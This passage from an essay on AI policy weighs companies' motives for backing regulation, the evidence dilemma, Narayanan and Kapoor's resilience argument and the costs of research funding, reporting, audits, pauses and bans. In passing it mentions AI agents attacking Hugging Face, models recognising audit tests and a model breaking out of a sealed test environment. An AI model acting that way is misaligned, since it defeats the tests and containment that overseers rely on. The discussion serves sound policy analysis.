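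Jordan dismisses the calls for regulation as "theater", because he thinks the companies know they will carry on and want to control how they are regulated. He could be right about their motives, and if so, evaluators whom the companies choose and pay would be a poor substitute for evaluators who answer to a government. The Indian Express reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, backs embedded evaluators but warns against leaving oversight to a few companies.

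### Who stands to gain

Almost everyone in this dispute has a commercial interest in it. Rules could protect Anthropic and OpenAI from cheaper rivals, and warnings about how powerful their models are also serve as advertising. Quartz calls an essay Amodei published in January 2026 partly "a positioning statement". Jordan suspects that both companies also want an excuse for missing their targets once they have to answer to shareholders. LeCun spent years at Meta while it was giving away open models, and he now runs a company that will do better if investors believe LLMs are a dead end.

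LeCun's accusations don't fit together very well. In Capacity's *Don't listen to CEOs*, he says that chief executives have a vested interest in "propping up the power of the products they sell". But he told Forlini that warning people that AI could kill them is the worst marketing campaign imaginable. Executives may exaggerate out of self-interest and do it badly, but if the warnings damage the business, self-interest is a poor explanation for them.

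Swoboda and colleagues note that tobacco and energy executives typically played down the risks of their products. A company that says its product might be catastrophic also invites regulation it may not like. Rogelberg (2025) reports in *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’* that Amodei wants heavier regulation and wants company heads, including himself, to make fewer decisions. One could construct a selfish motive for that view or for its opposite, so doing so isn't very informative.

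A fire alarm seller has a reason to exaggerate the danger of fire, and a landlord who doesn't want to buy alarms has a reason to play it down, so a tenant should discount what both say and look at the wiring. For AI, that means giving more weight to results that outsiders can check, and it is a reason to want companies to publish more of them.

### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments, because AI changes faster than good evidence about its risks arrives. If governments act early, they may lock in rules that turn out to be useless, as with the red flag. If they wait for conclusive evidence, people may suffer serious harm in the meantime, as in the second Comet crash.

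A rough calculation shows why the dilemma is worse for some policies than for others:

value of acting now = chance of harm × share of that chance removed × size of harm.

Suppose there is a 1% chance that AI agents will do $200 billion of damage next year. A reporting rule that cut that chance by a tenth would be worth 0.01 × 0.1 × $200 billion = $200 million, which is probably far more than a few dozen companies would spend on reporting. A pause that halved the chance would be worth $1 billion, which might well be less than the pause would cost. People who want a pause usually assume a much higher chance of harm or a much greater loss, such as extinction.

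The 1% figure is invented, and nobody has a reliable one to replace it. Governments can learn more at little cost. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports of near-misses from American pilots and others in aviation, so that investigators can learn from mistakes before anyone dies. A similar scheme for AI would suit LeCun's preference for learning from experience. If companies had to report how many tasks their agents completed as well as how many went wrong, it would also help to settle whether runaway agents are as rare as he hopes.

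### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the most developed case for a different kind of policy in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to matter as much as electricity did, and to spread as slowly. Factories took about 40 years to get the full benefit of electric power, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked in them. Narayanan and Kapoor think hospitals, banks and courts will also be slow to trust AI, and that people will find and correct many failures in the meantime.

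Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that aligning models can prevent much misuse. A shop and a fraudster can request the same persuasive email, and the model lacks the outside information that would distinguish them. Email filters and banks that query odd payments are better placed to stop the fraud, and they work whichever model wrote the message. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want governments to invest in resilience, the ability of a society to absorb harm and recover from it. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few approved companies, because everyone would then depend on the same few systems and share their weaknesses.

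Resilience is useful whether AGI is near or far. Better security at Hugging Face would have kept the agents out, whatever their goals. But Narayanan and Kapoor's argument relies on cautious customers to keep unreliable systems away from important work, and customers had no say over the research model behind most of that attack. AI companies also adopt their own inventions much faster than hospitals adopt them. Resilience can't replace alignment if a single failure could be too large to recover from, a possibility Narayanan and Kapoor consider very speculative.

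### What each policy costs

Governments can compare policies without first deciding when AGI will arrive by asking how bad the consequences of each would be if AGI came sooner or later than they expected.

| Policy | Cost if AGI is near | Cost if AGI is far |
|---|---|---|
| Research funding | Money and skilled people, at a time when both are scarce | Some work on designs that nobody ends up using |
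| Incident reporting | Staff time, and some risk of revealing weaknesses to attackers | The same, though the reports still help with today's agents |
| Outside audits | Delayed releases, and false confidence if a model recognises the tests | A burden on small firms, and tests that go out of date |
| A pause of some months | Later benefits, and a chance for careless rivals to catch up | The same, with little to learn about a design that doesn't exist |
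| A ban | Benefits lost for as long as it lasts, and intrusive inspections worldwide | Perhaps decades of lost benefits and restricted research |

The first three policies would do little harm if the forecast behind them proved wrong, so even a government that fully accepted LeCun's timetable could adopt them, provided it kept the burden on small developers low. A pause or a ban risks much more. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told The Indian Express that regulation isn't enough and called for an immediate and indefinite international moratorium. That demand is reasonable if he is right that the companies' work "could kill us all", but a moratorium would sacrifice a great deal if AGI is fifty years away.

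A government can also pass a law now whose requirements apply only after a specified event. If a model broke out of a sealed test environment, for example, the law might require its developer to stop training it until outsiders had found the cause. Such a law would place very little burden on developers if LeCun is right that decent engineering will prevent break-outs. Legislators would have to define a break-out precisely and give someone outside the company the power to declare one.
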